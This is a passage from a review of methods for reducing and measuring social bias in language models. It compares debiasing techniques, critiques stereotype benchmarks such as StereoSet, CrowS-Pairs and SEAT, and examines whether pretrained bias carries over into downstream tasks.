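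| Technique | Llama 3.1, BBQ | Qwen 2.5 7B, BBQ | Qwen 3, BBQ | Llama 3.1, FairMT | Qwen 2.5 7B, FairMT | Qwen 3, FairMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 44.3 | 50.3 | 76.8 | 58.8 | 79.9 |
| Self-Awareness | 52.6 | 46.7 | 61.3 | 89.2 | 94.2 | 95.9 |
| Self-Reflection | 82.7 | 58.4 | 91.3 | 83.0 | 84.1 | 96.9 |
| Self-Help | 95.5 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 66.7 | 82.6 |
| Chain-of-thought | 82.8 | 87.2 | 92.0 | 94.4 | 95.2 | 98.6 |
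| Fine-tuning | 52.1 | 44.4 | 40.3 | 82.1 | 65.7 | 81.9 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 43.4 | 45.9 | 82.5 | 59.6 | 83.3 |
| Task Vector | 82.8 | 64.6 | 47.3 | 80.6 | 63.8 | 84.0 |
| Safe RLHF | 46.1 | 38.8 | n/a | 88.7 | 44.4 | n/a |

Xu and colleagues conclude that prompting generally works better than training. Chain-of-thought prompting was the best technique for all seven models on FairMT-Bench and for five of the seven on BBQ. In tests on five sizes of Qwen 2.5, prompting worked better as the models got larger, while the results of training stayed about the same.

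The BBQ prompt names two people and tells the model to choose one, and an answer counts as unbiased if it goes against the stereotype or declines to choose. A model that always picks a person, without favouring or opposing the stereotype, therefore scores 50. Llama 3.1 started at 52.4, so it had almost no overall preference to correct. Its rise to 95.5 with Self-Help must come from declining to choose or from favouring the answer against the stereotype, which would also be a bias. Xu and colleagues give a similar explanation for the poor results of Safe RLHF, which made the models less likely to answer "unknown".

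Declining is the right response to these questions, so the improvement on this test is real. But the test has no questions that the model should answer, and Yang and colleagues found that debiasing prompts do the most harm on such questions. Xu and colleagues checked for lost abilities after training but not with the prompts. Fine-tuning and DPO did almost no harm. Task Vector scored well on BBQ but lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy by 22.6 points on yes-or-no questions and by 34 points on a test of cause and effect.

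### Why the older methods are missing

*BiasFreeBench* includes eight methods, none of which is among the five that Meade and colleagues compared. Xu and colleagues say that researchers mainly designed and evaluated the older methods for models that assign probabilities to text. That is a reason to doubt that the older methods suit chat models, but it doesn't show that they fail. Six of the seven models in *BiasFreeBench* have public weights, so INLP or Self-Debias could have been run on them. Drechsel and Herbold ran INLP on Llama, and Xiao and colleagues ran Self-Debias on four instruction-tuned Llama models.

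In this comparison, newer techniques replaced the older ones without beating them in a test. Some of the older ideas survive in a different form. Self-Reflection follows the prompts of Gallegos and colleagues, who borrowed the name Self-Debias but not its algorithm. Fine-tuning on replies that go against a stereotype has much the same aim as one-sided CDA.

### Which rankings hold

The two comparisons of older methods agree more closely than their headline results suggest. In both, INLP and SentenceDebias led for gender, and Self-Debias led for race and religion. The headline results differ because Meade and colleagues put Self-Debias first, while Drechsel and Herbold ranked it below INLP and SentenceDebias for gender. In Meade and colleagues' results, however, those two methods each had seven improvements out of eight for gender. The ranking therefore held when the later study added two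 Llama models. The studies share code, tests and some models, so the later one is not fully independent confirmation, and only two of its seven models are LLMs.

The ranking of CDA and dropout varies much more between studies. On BERT, Webster and colleagues found that dropout did better on pronouns and CDA did better on sentence similarity. Meade and colleagues found little difference between the two, and Drechsel and Herbold ranked CDA higher for gender.

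Whether prompting beats training depends on the test. Unlike Xu and colleagues, Chand and colleagues found that training did better, with BiasEdit lowering the stereotype score far more often than prompting did. Both groups trained on StereoSet, but Chand and colleagues also tested on it, while Xu and colleagues tested on BBQ and FairMT-Bench. Training may therefore mostly teach a model to do well on material like its training examples. A fair comparison would test both approaches on questions unlike the training data, including some that the model has enough information to answer.

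## What the stereotype tests show in old and new models

Most rankings of debiasing methods depend on StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and SEAT. If these tests are faulty, a method can score better without reducing bias. Critics found problems in all three when researchers still used them mainly on BERT and GPT-2, and using them on chat models has created new problems.

### Problems with the test items

Su Lin Blodgett and others audited stereotype tests in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021). The audit found ambiguities, unstated assumptions and poor-quality data in both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, according to *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021).

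Items with problems of this kind are easy to find. Chand and colleagues quote a StereoSet item that begins "My neighbor is Hispanic". The stereotyped continuation is "He doesn't speak English", and the anti-stereotype is "He went to college and is a teacher". A teacher with a degree may speak only Spanish, so a model can prefer the second sentence without rejecting the first. The second sentence is also twice as long, and each extra word makes a sentence less probable, so a score that doesn't correct for length favors the stereotype.

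Meade and colleagues illustrate the other StereoSet format with "our housekeeper is ___" and the options "Mexican", "American" and "computer". "American" is more common than "Mexican" in English text, which could hide a stereotype about Mexicans. "Computer" isn't grammatical there, so a model could rank it last with very little language ability.

The scoring can also cause problems. Meade and colleagues replaced the original CrowS-Pairs score because other research suggested that it depends on how well a model's probabilities are calibrated. But their version brings back the word-frequency problem that the original was designed to avoid.

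### Small choices that change the result

SEAT's templates, such as "This is the ___", are supposed to carry no meaning of their own, so the choice of template should not matter. Delobelle and colleagues checked this by drawing 20 random sets of ten professions and measuring the gender bias of each set with different templates. If the templates measure the same thing, sets that score as more biased with one template should also score as more biased with the others.

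Results from different sentence templates often did not agree. When the researchers used the vector of BERT's start-of-sentence marker, as the original SEAT does, many correlations between templates were weak and some were negative. Results for "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" had a slight negative correlation, even though the two templates contain the same words.

A second experiment measured how much each template changes the words that the model expects in the blank. The measure is relative entropy, which is 0 when two templates lead to identical predictions:

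D = sum over all words w of P(w | template) × log[P(w | template) / P(w | "This is the ___")]

The table gives results for some of the templates, first for the whole vocabulary and then for gendered words only. The last two templates are controls meant to carry meaning.

| Template | All words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| That is the ___ | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| There is the ___ | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| The ___ is there | 1.15 | 0.14 |
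| The ___ is a person | 2.35 | 0.17 |
| The ___ is a (second blank) | 2.57 | 0.83 |
| The ___ is an engineer | 4.70 | 1.49 |
| The ___ is a nurse with superior technical skills | 5.02 | 0.72 |

Most of the supposedly neutral templates are much closer to "This is the ___" than the controls are, so the idea has some merit. But the template with two blanks changes the predictions for gendered words more than the sentence about a nurse does.

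The choice of vector also affects the results. Delobelle and colleagues compared six ways of getting a word's vector from BERT, such as using the start marker or averaging the vectors of the word's pieces. The two methods that used the start marker correlated only weakly with the other four and with each other. Using the vector of the word itself gave more consistent results across templates. They also cite earlier work by Maria Antoniak and David Mimno showing that the choice of words in a word list can strongly affect the measured bias.

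Before any debiasing, BERT-base's average effect size on the SEAT gender tests was 0.27 lower in Liang and colleagues' experiments than in Meade and colleagues' later comparison. That gap is larger than the change any debiasing method except INLP made to BERT in the later study. SEAT scores are therefore only meaningful within one study, and small improvements mean little even there. SEAT also failed to find significant gender bias in GPT-2, which is another reason to doubt it.

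Delobelle and colleagues also checked whether different tests rank five masked models in the same order. Some tests correlated strongly, but CrowS-Pairs correlated less with *Bias in Bios*, which they attribute to faulty items in CrowS-Pairs. With only five models, though, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The study gives users good reason not to assume the tests are interchangeable, but only weak evidence about which one is right.

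They recommend avoiding most tests based on vectors, and combining tests of word probabilities with tests on real tasks. One test they suggest corrects for how common a word is. BERT gives "He" a probability of 0.615 at the start of "___ is a doctor", but part of this is a general preference for "he". The test therefore compares 0.615 with the probability BERT gives "He" when the profession is also hidden.

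### How damage can look like fairness

Because random choices give a neutral stereotype score of 50, even partial damage can look like an improvement. Suppose that damage makes a model choose at random on a share q of the StereoSet items and leaves its other choices unchanged. On average, its new scores are

ss′ = 50 + (1 − q) × (ss − 50)

lms′ = 50 + (1 − q) × (lms − 50)

The table applies these formulas to the published scores of BERT-base and to an invented model with stronger stereotypes and better language ability. ICAT, the combined score, is supposed to show when a method has merely damaged a model.

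| Share of random choices | BERT-base: stereotype score | BERT-base: language score | BERT-base: ICAT | Invented model: stereotype score | Invented model: language score | Invented model: ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.3 | 85.4 | 71.2 | 72.0 | 92.0 | 51.5 |
| 25% | 56.2 | 76.6 | 67.0 | 66.5 | 81.5 | 54.6 |
| 50% | 54.2 | 67.7 | 62.1 | 61.0 | 71.0 | 55.4 |
| 100% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

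For BERT, ICAT works as intended and falls as the damage increases. For the invented model, ICAT rises until about half the choices are random, so a user who looked only at ICAT would conclude that the damage had helped. At a language modeling score of 90, some damage raises ICAT whenever the stereotype score is above about 65. Limisiewicz and colleagues measured gender scores of 68 to 72 for the first LLaMA models, so LLMs can easily fall in this range.

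Chand and colleagues' formula for the language modeling score makes the problem worse. It counts an item as a success if either meaningful sentence is more probable than the unrelated one. A model that assigns probabilities at random would succeed on two-thirds of the items, because the unrelated sentence would be the most probable in only a third of them. Its language modeling score and ICAT would both be about 67, not the 50 that the paper states. If their results follow this formula, their ICAT scores penalize damage less than the original ones do.

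CrowS-Pairs has no unrelated option, so its score does not distinguish a broken model from an unbiased one. Drechsel and Herbold's fine-tuned RoBERTa model, for example, scored close to 50 but was probably broken. A useful control would be to damage a copy of the original model at random until its perplexity matches the debiased model's. The debiased model's stereotype score would count as evidence of debiasing only if it were better than the damaged copy's.

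Stereotype scores can also miss improvements. They depend on which of two sentences is more probable, but not by how much. If a method cut every preference from 90% versus 10% to 55% versus 45%, the score would stay the same. And a score of 50 could come from a model with strong stereotypes about some groups and strong opposite preferences about others.

### Putting the tests to chat models

A chat model may give "He doesn't speak English" a high probability on StereoSet and still never write it about a user's neighbour. Three of the ten models that Chand and colleagues tested were instruction-tuned or chat versions, and for these the stereotype score measures a tendency that users rarely see. That tendency may still matter when the model writes a story or completes a document.

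Testers who can't get probabilities from a closed model can ask it to choose between two sentences instead. The model may refuse, however, and testers must then decide how to count refusals. Leaving them out limits the test to questions harmless enough for the model to answer, but if refusals count as neutral, a model can look fair by refusing often.

The tests may also be in the models' training data. StereoSet has a private test set, but Chand and colleagues and many others use the public part. Memorizing the public part could move a model's score in either direction, because it contains equal numbers of stereotypes and anti-stereotypes. From BBQ, a model could learn that "not enough information" is often the right answer to questions of this type. It is unclear how much this has affected published scores.

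### An association test for models that only return text

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, turned the association test into a prompt. The prompt lists words in random order and asks the model to write one of two names or group terms after each, for example "Julia" or "Ben" after words like "wedding" and "office". The score is

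bias = N(a, A) / [N(a, A) + N(a, B)] + N(b, B) / [N(b, A) + N(b, B)] − 1

Here a and b are the two names, A is the set of words stereotypically linked to a, and B is the set linked to b. N(a, A) is the number of words from A that the model paired with a. A score of 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype, 0 means no preference, and −1 means every pairing goes against it.

In one example, GPT-4 had to pair 14 school subjects with "girl" or "boy". It paired "girl" with five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" with five sciences and two humanities subjects. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

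The researchers chose this approach because GPT-4 did well on more direct tests. On BBQ questions that didn't give enough information to answer, it correctly picked no one 98% of the time. In 70 yes-or-no decisions that stated the person's group, its answer was yes for 90.3% of women and 89.5% of men, and for 90.8% of Black people and 89.2% of white people.

Bai and colleagues ran the association test with 21 stereotypes from psychology on eight models: two versions of GPT, two of Claude 3, three of Llama 2 Chat, and Alpaca (7 billion weights). The table gives some of the scores for the main prompt from their supplement.

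| Association | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 Chat 70B | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The words "black" and "white" with bad and good | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Disability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Age | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Gender and career | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Gender and science | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Black and white people's names with bad and good | 0.00 | −0.29 | 0.09 | −0.03 |
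| Hispanic and white people's names with bad and good | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| All 21 stereotypes | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The models clearly make stereotyped associations about gender, age and disability. The results for race are harder to interpret. Nearly all the models paired "black" with words like "horrible" and "white" with words like "lovely", but they showed no such pattern with names. The first result may be partly about colours, because English has used black as a colour of evil and misfortune for centuries. The second doesn't show that the models are free of racial bias, because the test used family names such as Johnson and Miller, which are weak signals of race.

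Some scores were unstable. GPT-4's score for Hispanic names was 0.89 in a pilot study and 0.00 a few months later. Its score for Arab and Muslim names went from 0.56 to −1, with no variation between runs. With a different version of the prompt, it was 0.21. A change in the model or a scoring error could explain such a jump better than a real reversal of its associations.

Larger Llama 2 models had higher average scores on the association test, at 0.03 for 7 billion weights, 0.13 for 13 billion and 0.25 for 70 billion. Part of this difference comes from how refusals were counted. Bai and colleagues say in the article that no model refused the test, but their supplement has no score for the smallest model on six of the 21 stereotypes, and they explain there that missing scores mean refusals. The reported averages can be reproduced only by counting these six as 0, the score of an unbiased model.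 Leaving them out would raise the smallest model's average to 0.04, which is still low.

### From associations to decisions

Bai and colleagues wrote a decision task for each stereotype to test whether the models' associations affect their choices. In one task, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then decides who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. In another, it recommends a Black and a white candidate for executive and secretary jobs. The models made stereotyped choices more often than chance for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but the effects were weaker than in the association test. The models refused about 20% of these tasks.

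When GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, its association score helped predict its decision. The odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high at a score of 1 as at a score of 0, a difference that would raise a probability of 50% to 73%. But GPT-4 had already written pairs like "home – Julia" before it made the decision, so it may have been staying consistent with its own text. The decision tasks also closely copy the content of the association test, which the researchers acknowledge may make them less realistic.

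The form of the question also matters. GPT-4 was less biased when it assessed one person at a time than when it had to choose between two. Assessing individuals, it approved of female students studying science 91% of the time and the humanities 100% of the time. A forced choice reveals a slight preference that a yes-or-no question hides, so it is a sensitive test but a poor guide to how often a model would discriminate in practice. Forced-choice tests are most relevant to systems that rank people against each other.

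*What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (Jessica, 2024), a statistics blog post about an early version of the paper, gives several reasons for caution. Some associations are accurate or useful. A model should probably link yoga with women more than with men, and it needs to encode the fact that men have historically been more likely to work outside the home. Further training mainly changes a model's responses to inputs like those it was trained on, so a determined tester can always find prompts that still produce stereotypes. The size of the effect depends on which prompts the tester chooses, and there is no agreed way to choose them. Jessica suggests concentrating on tasks that people are likely to give a model, such as ranking job applicants.

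Bai and colleagues partly agree. They don't want models without any such associations, because a model that knows nothing about stereotypes can't recognize them. They present the test as a first sign of where to look for discrimination, which seems the right use for it. The objection about accurate associations is convincing for the word pairs but much less so for the job recommendations, because steering a Black applicant towards the secretary's job is unfair whatever the employment statistics are.

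The older vector tests still have some relevance to newer models. Bai and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with WEAT-style scores from OpenAI's separate embedding models, because GPT-4's own vectors are not public. The two measures correlated at 0.36 for individual prompts and at 0.72 when averaged by stereotype. In Llama 3 (8 billion weights), whose vectors are public, they also agreed on average but not for individual prompts. In both cases, the models' answers predicted their decisions better than the vectors did. A vector test may therefore indicate which stereotypes a model has learned, but it can't predict how the model will respond to a particular request.

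Researchers still use both kinds of test. Chand and colleagues chose StereoSet in 2025 because it covers several kinds of bias and scores language ability separately. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the prompt-based association test. It also cites evidence that the bias LLMs show when asked directly often differs from the bias in their associations, and that debiasing aimed at the first may not affect the second. If so, a lower BBQ score after debiasing is weak evidence that the model's associations are less biased, and researchers would have to test for both kinds of bias.

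## Whether bias in a pretrained model reaches the tasks it is used for

StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and SEAT measure a model's own probabilities and vectors, but people usually debias a model to get fairer results in tasks such as job screening or comment moderation. They assume that a pretrained model passes its biases on to the systems people build with it. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named this the bias transfer hypothesis in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. If it is true, debiasing a model once benefits everyone who uses it. Several experiments on word vectors and fine-tuned models found little support for it, which gave researchers a strong reason to work on each task's own data instead. A later study of prompted LLMs found a very close link between bias in the pretrained model and bias in its results on tasks.

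### Making word vectors more and less biased

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether bias in word vectors reaches the applications that use them. They counted 34 papers from major conferences since January 2020 that used the bias metrics WEAT or SEAT, but knew of no research confirming that debiased vectors make applications fairer.

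They trained vectors with word2vec and with fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from pieces of the word. They measured the vectors' bias with WEAT, trained a system for some task on top of them, and measured how much better the system worked for one group than for another. To get enough data points, they changed the bias in both directions and repeated the process, using two methods:

- **Before training**, they deleted some of the stereotypical sentences from the text, such as those about female housekeepers, or some of the anti-stereotypical ones. They never removed more than 5% of the text.
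- **After training**, they moved the vectors for pairs like "she" and "housekeeper" further apart or closer together.

The two tasks were identifying whom a pronoun refers to in English, tested on WinoBias, and detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. Across hundreds of trained systems, WEAT scores had no consistent relationship with bias on the tasks. The clearest link was a moderate positive correlation on WinoBias for systems using word2vec, but those using fastText showed none. English hate speech detection showed no overall correlation. For recall (the share of hateful tweets that the system catches), changing the vectors after training gave a moderate positive correlation, and changing the text before training gave a moderate negative one. The Spanish results showed no overall positive correlation for bias against either women or migrants.

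The choice of word-embedding program could reverse the bias. Before any debiasing, English systems using fastText were 10 points more precise on hate speech against men than on hate speech against women, while those using word2vec were 4 points less precise.

WinoBias and the WEAT tests both use words for common careers, so it makes sense that they agreed best. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the task data. This produced a moderate to high correlation with WinoBias, but the correlation with hate speech detection was still weak or absent. The original paper's title is therefore too sweeping for pronoun resolution, though it holds for hate speech detection.

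### Changing a model before fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues used RoBERTa-base, a masked language model with 125 million weights. They changed its bias in several ways, fine-tuned each version and checked whether the bias on the task had changed too. One task was to predict occupations from biographies in the *Bias in Bios* dataset, with pronouns removed. The other was to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. Classifiers for this task tend to flag harmless comments that mention groups such as gay people.

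For the biographies, they measured the pretrained model's bias with sentences like "she is a nurse":

bias = log [P("she" | occupation) / P("she")] − log [P("he" | occupation) / P("he")]

Here P("she") is the probability of "she" when the occupation is hidden as well. The measure of task bias was the true positive rate for women divided by the rate for men.

The most drastic change was to skip pretraining and start from random weights. Accuracy on the biographies fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, but the pattern of bias across the 28 occupations hardly changed, correlating at 0.93 with that of the pretrained model. SentenceDebias, which subtracts a gender direction, also made little difference, with a correlation of 0.96 even when the researchers subtracted 50 times the usual amount. At every strength, the classifier was about 1.3 times as likely to recognize a male surgeon as a female one.

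Without any changes, pretrained bias and task bias did correlate across occupations, at 0.43. Steed and colleagues suspected that both reflect the same facts about who does which job, so they fitted a regression:

log(rate for women / rate for men) = β₀ + β₁ × pretrained bias + β₂ × share of women's biographies + controls

In the unmodified model, pretrained bias explained only 3% of the variation. Adding the share of women in each occupation's biographies raised this to 50%. Across all the pretrained versions, a 10-point increase in the share of women was associated with a 6.5% higher ratio. A 0.3 decrease in pretrained bias, about what debiasing achieved for nurses, was associated with only a 0.5% change in the ratio.

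Balancing the numbers of men and women in each occupation did not help. The bias after balancing correlated at 0.94 with the bias before. The share of women in an occupation is probably a stand-in for other differences in how people write about men and women in the same job, such as surgeons, and those differences remain when the numbers are equal.

The comments give the hypothesis more support. The researchers removed every comment that mentioned an identity term from the training data. Without pretraining, the resulting pattern of bias had almost no correlation with the original (0.09), but with pretraining the correlation was 0.93. RoBERTa still classified the single word "gay" as toxic. The bias here must have come from pretraining, presumably because people often use the word as an insult on the web.

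The experiment without pretraining shows that the biographies are enough to teach a model the bias, but not that pretraining would add nothing if the biographies were neutral. The model was also trained on over 300,000 biographies, and a model fine-tuned on a few hundred examples might keep more of its original bias.

### Debiased models on biographies and comments

*How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) compared three debiasing methods on BERT-large and ALBERT-large. The first was SentenceDebias. The second was CDA, which adds gender-swapped text to the training data, and for this the study used models that Webster and colleagues had already pretrained. The third, Context-debias, retrains a model until its vectors for words like "nurse" are at right angles to those for gendered words.

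The researchers measured intrinsic bias with SEAT and with a score based on word probabilities. They also trained a classifier to tell words like "mother" from words like "father", then applied it to the vectors of stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer". An accuracy of 50% would mean that the vectors no longer reveal the stereotype. The table gives the results for BERT-large, and the last two columns were measured after fine-tuning on biographies from 14 professions. The final column shows how much the model's predictions changed on average when they swapped the gendered words and names in a biography.

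| Version | SEAT | Word probabilities | Classifier accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Change after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.68 | 1.30 | 78% | 0.135 | 0.051 |
| Context-debias | 0.26 | 1.65 | 62% | 0.140 | 0.051 |
| SentenceDebias | 1.68 | 0.51 | 76% | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| CDA | 1.15 | 0.41 | 75% | 0.132 | 0.047 |

No method changed the gap by more than the margin of error of 0.02 to 0.03. The two intrinsic tests also gave conflicting results. Context-debias removed most of the bias measured by SEAT but increased the bias measured by word probabilities.

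SentenceDebias shows why a better intrinsic score may not help. After debiasing, the classifier could still sort stereotyped words almost as well as before, but its average confidence fell from 0.20 to 0.02 above an even guess. Fine-tuning can give the weak signal that remains a large weight, so a task classifier can still use it. SentenceDebias made predictions far less sensitive to swapped words, because it removes the gender direction from the finished sentence vector. But the gap in true positive rates remained, so it must depend on other clues in the biographies.

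Tokpo and colleagues concluded that changing the task data works better than intrinsic debiasing, and that combining the two works best. The evidence for this is weak on the biographies. Adding gender-swapped copies of the training examples lowered the gap from 0.135 to 0.122, and starting from the CDA model lowered it to 0.116, but both changes are within the margin of error. The benefit was clearer on toxic comments, where the swapped copies lowered the gap in false positive rates from 0.118 to 0.065.

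They also criticized how Steed and colleagues measured the effect of SentenceDebias. SentenceDebias can lower a score based on pronouns by changing how the model handles pronouns, without changing the associations of the occupations, so some of the apparent reduction in pretrained bias may not have been real. This objection does not affect the result for the model with no pretraining.

### Measures that do not match

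The intrinsic tests could be the problem, if they miss the biases that matter for a task. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues examined this in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022), using 19 models, from small versions of BERT to GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion weights. For each test, they scored a model separately for each group and took the variance of those scores, so a model that treats all groups alike has a variance of 0. They checked whether models with a high variance on one test also had a high variance on another.

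Tests of bias in vectors and word probabilities had correlations from −0.58 to 0.73 with tests of toxicity and sentiment, depending on the pair of tests and the kind of group. StereoSet scores did not correlate significantly with how stereotyped the models' own writing was (−0.32 for gender, −0.18 for race and 0.10 for religion).

Matching the tests more closely raised some of the correlations between them. When the researchers based the vector test on toxic words instead of unpleasant ones, its correlation with toxic writing about gender rose from 0.21 to 0.91, but for race it stayed at 0.41. Using the same racial groups in both stereotype tests raised the correlation only from −0.18 to 0.08. The tests of writing are also unstable. For five prompts to GPT-2, doubling the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, raised the share of negative sentences from 4.6% to 15.6%.

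Only 12 of the models could be used in the writing tests. With so few, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the study cannot rule out a moderate link. It does show that StereoSet is a poor predictor of what a model writes, even when the model continues a prompt without fine-tuning.

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) debiased RoBERTa on a task and measured the effect on its intrinsic bias. They found that a WEAT-style test could miss bias that remained in the model. They proposed a different measure, based on how easily a classifier can extract gender from the model's vectors, and it correlated strongly with bias on tasks.

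But they had computed this measure on the same texts as the task. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) computed it on WinoBias sentences instead, the correlation almost disappeared (r² = 0.025). The better measure may therefore have worked because of the shared texts. Delobelle and colleagues also found that existing intrinsic measures did not predict unfair allocation on tasks.

### Debiasing that survived fine-tuning

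Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, got a more encouraging result by debiasing RoBERTa while they trained it on a task. In one experiment, they split a collection of posts from the social network Gab in half. They fine-tuned the model to detect hate speech on one half, with a penalty for relying on group names:

total loss = task loss + α × sum over group names of (change in the prediction when the name is removed)²

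They then replaced the model's final classification layer and fine-tuned the model on the other half without the penalty. The first two result columns show how far false positive rates for texts mentioning particular groups differed from the overall rate. The last column shows accuracy on harmless newspaper sentences that mention such groups.

| Training | Difference on Gab posts | Difference on template sentences | Accuracy on news |
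|---|---|---|---|
| One round, no debiasing | 35.6 | 21.5 | 68.6% |
| Two rounds, no debiasing | 37.4 | 17.7 | 75.4% |
| Two rounds, debiasing in the first | 34.3 | 10.0 | 81.4% |
| One round, with debiasing | 18.7 | 4.8 | 84.1% |

Much of the benefit survived the second round on the templates, but little survived on the Gab posts. Debiasing during the final training still worked best on all three tests. Jin and colleagues report that the benefit also extended to other datasets and tasks, although debiasing for several kinds of bias at once gave less stable results.

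Steed and colleagues regard their results as compatible with those of Jin and colleagues, who trained the model directly against a known error, such as flagging "I am a Muslim" as hateful. SentenceDebias, by contrast, removes a general gender direction without using information about the task.

Changes inside a model can affect its results in other settings too, as they did in Dawkins and colleagues' experiments on BERT. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) changed the gender bias in the input vectors of an LSTM, an older kind of language model, and the model's bias on later tasks also changed.

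### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

Researchers at Apple ran the most direct retest on LLMs. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024) presented the first version, and Sivakumar and colleagues extended it in 2025. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion weights), Falcon (40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion).

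Both kinds of bias came from the same WinoBias sentences and the same measure. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers computed

selection bias = share of "he" sentences in which the model picks the occupation − share of "she" sentences in which it does

If a model picks "nurse" in 20% of the "he" sentences and 70% of the "she" sentences, the selection bias for nurses is −50 points. For intrinsic bias, the model continued a text; for task bias, it answered a multiple-choice question with the two occupations and "Unknown" as options, after seeing either no solved examples or three. The table gives the average size of the bias in points, ignoring its direction.

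| Model | Continuing a text | Question, no examples | Question, three examples | Correlation, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 27.8 | 25.7 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 0.95 |

The correlation between the occupations' biases before and after prompting was at least 0.94 for all four models, with or without examples. For prompts without examples, the paper prints the same figures for Mistral as for Llama 3 8B, probably by mistake. Versions of Mistral and Falcon without instruction tuning gave correlations of at least 0.96, so instruction tuning does not explain the link.

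Bias can shrink even when the correlation stays high. In Llama 3 70B, it fell by more than half, but the occupations that leaned male or female before still leaned the same way. In Llama 3 8B, bias fell from 27.7 to 7.3 points on sentences where the grammar determines who is meant. Where either occupation is possible, it rose slightly, from 46.0 to 48.7, even though the model could have answered "Unknown".

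The correlation stayed strong when the prompt changed. With 20 to 100 solved examples in the prompt, it never fell below 0.90 for Llama 3 8B. Average bias was lowest, at 15.1 points, with 100 examples that contradicted the stereotypes and focused on the most biased occupations. Asking the model to reason step by step left the correlation at 0.98. The researchers write that reasoning made the answers fairer overall, but their table shows an average bias of 34.4 points with reasoning and 27.8 without it.

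For other attributes, they tested Llama 3 8B on questions from BBQ. Without examples, the correlations were 0.99 for socioeconomic status, 0.98 for age, 0.81 for physical appearance, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. These figures are much weaker evidence than the one for gender, because each correlation compares only a few groups, repeated over five runs. Age has two groups, old and not old, so a correlation near 1 shows little more than that their order stayed the same. The researchers also reported only the attributes with statistically significant results, which makes the link look more general than it may be.

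### Prompts meant to break the link

Sivakumar and colleagues then tried several debiasing prompts. One asks for an answer free of gender bias, and another, from Gallegos and colleagues, asks the model to answer again. A third method has the model answer the question with neutral placeholders before it sees the original words. Sivakumar and colleagues' own method adds a false statement that reverses a stereotype, such as that all (or most) flutists are men and all (or most) drummers are women. Each cell in the table gives the average bias in points, then its correlation with intrinsic bias.

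| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8 / 0.98 | 9.9 / 0.94 | 28.2 / 0.97 |
| Request for fairness | 25.8 / 0.96 | 11.8 / 0.94 | 29.7 / 0.98 |
| Answer again | 29.6 / 0.97 | 10.6 / 0.95 | 29.6 / 0.97 |
| Neutral placeholders | 5.7 / 0.69 | 6.0 / 0.88 | 18.0 / 0.93 |
| Reversed stereotype, "all" | 18.1 / −0.62 | 29.0 / −0.80 | 15.5 / 0.87 |
| Reversed stereotype, "most" | 9.3 / −0.47 | 18.1 / −0.74 | 12.3 / 0.58 |

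Asking models to be fair or to give a second answer hardly helped. In the earlier version of the study, even asking Llama 3 8B to embrace misogyny raised its bias only from 27.8 to 32.8 points, and the correlation stayed at 0.97.

The researchers judged the prompts largely by whether they weakened the correlation, which is a poor measure of success. In Llama 3 70B, the statement with "all" changed the correlation from 0.94 to −0.80 but nearly tripled the bias, as the model's stereotypes reversed. Placeholders reduced Falcon's bias by more than a third with almost no effect on the correlation. They were the only method that reduced the bias in all three models, though Falcon's accuracy on sentences with a clear answer fell from 92.8% to 77.1%.

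Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning respond better to debiasing, but four models are too few to establish this. Llama 3 70B scored highest on a test of knowledge and reasoning, yet the placeholders weakened the correlation more in Llama 3 8B.

### Why the older results still stand

The Apple study shows that a model's bias when prompted can remain closely linked to the bias it had after pretraining. The study changed several things at once, so it does not show that the earlier researchers were wrong.

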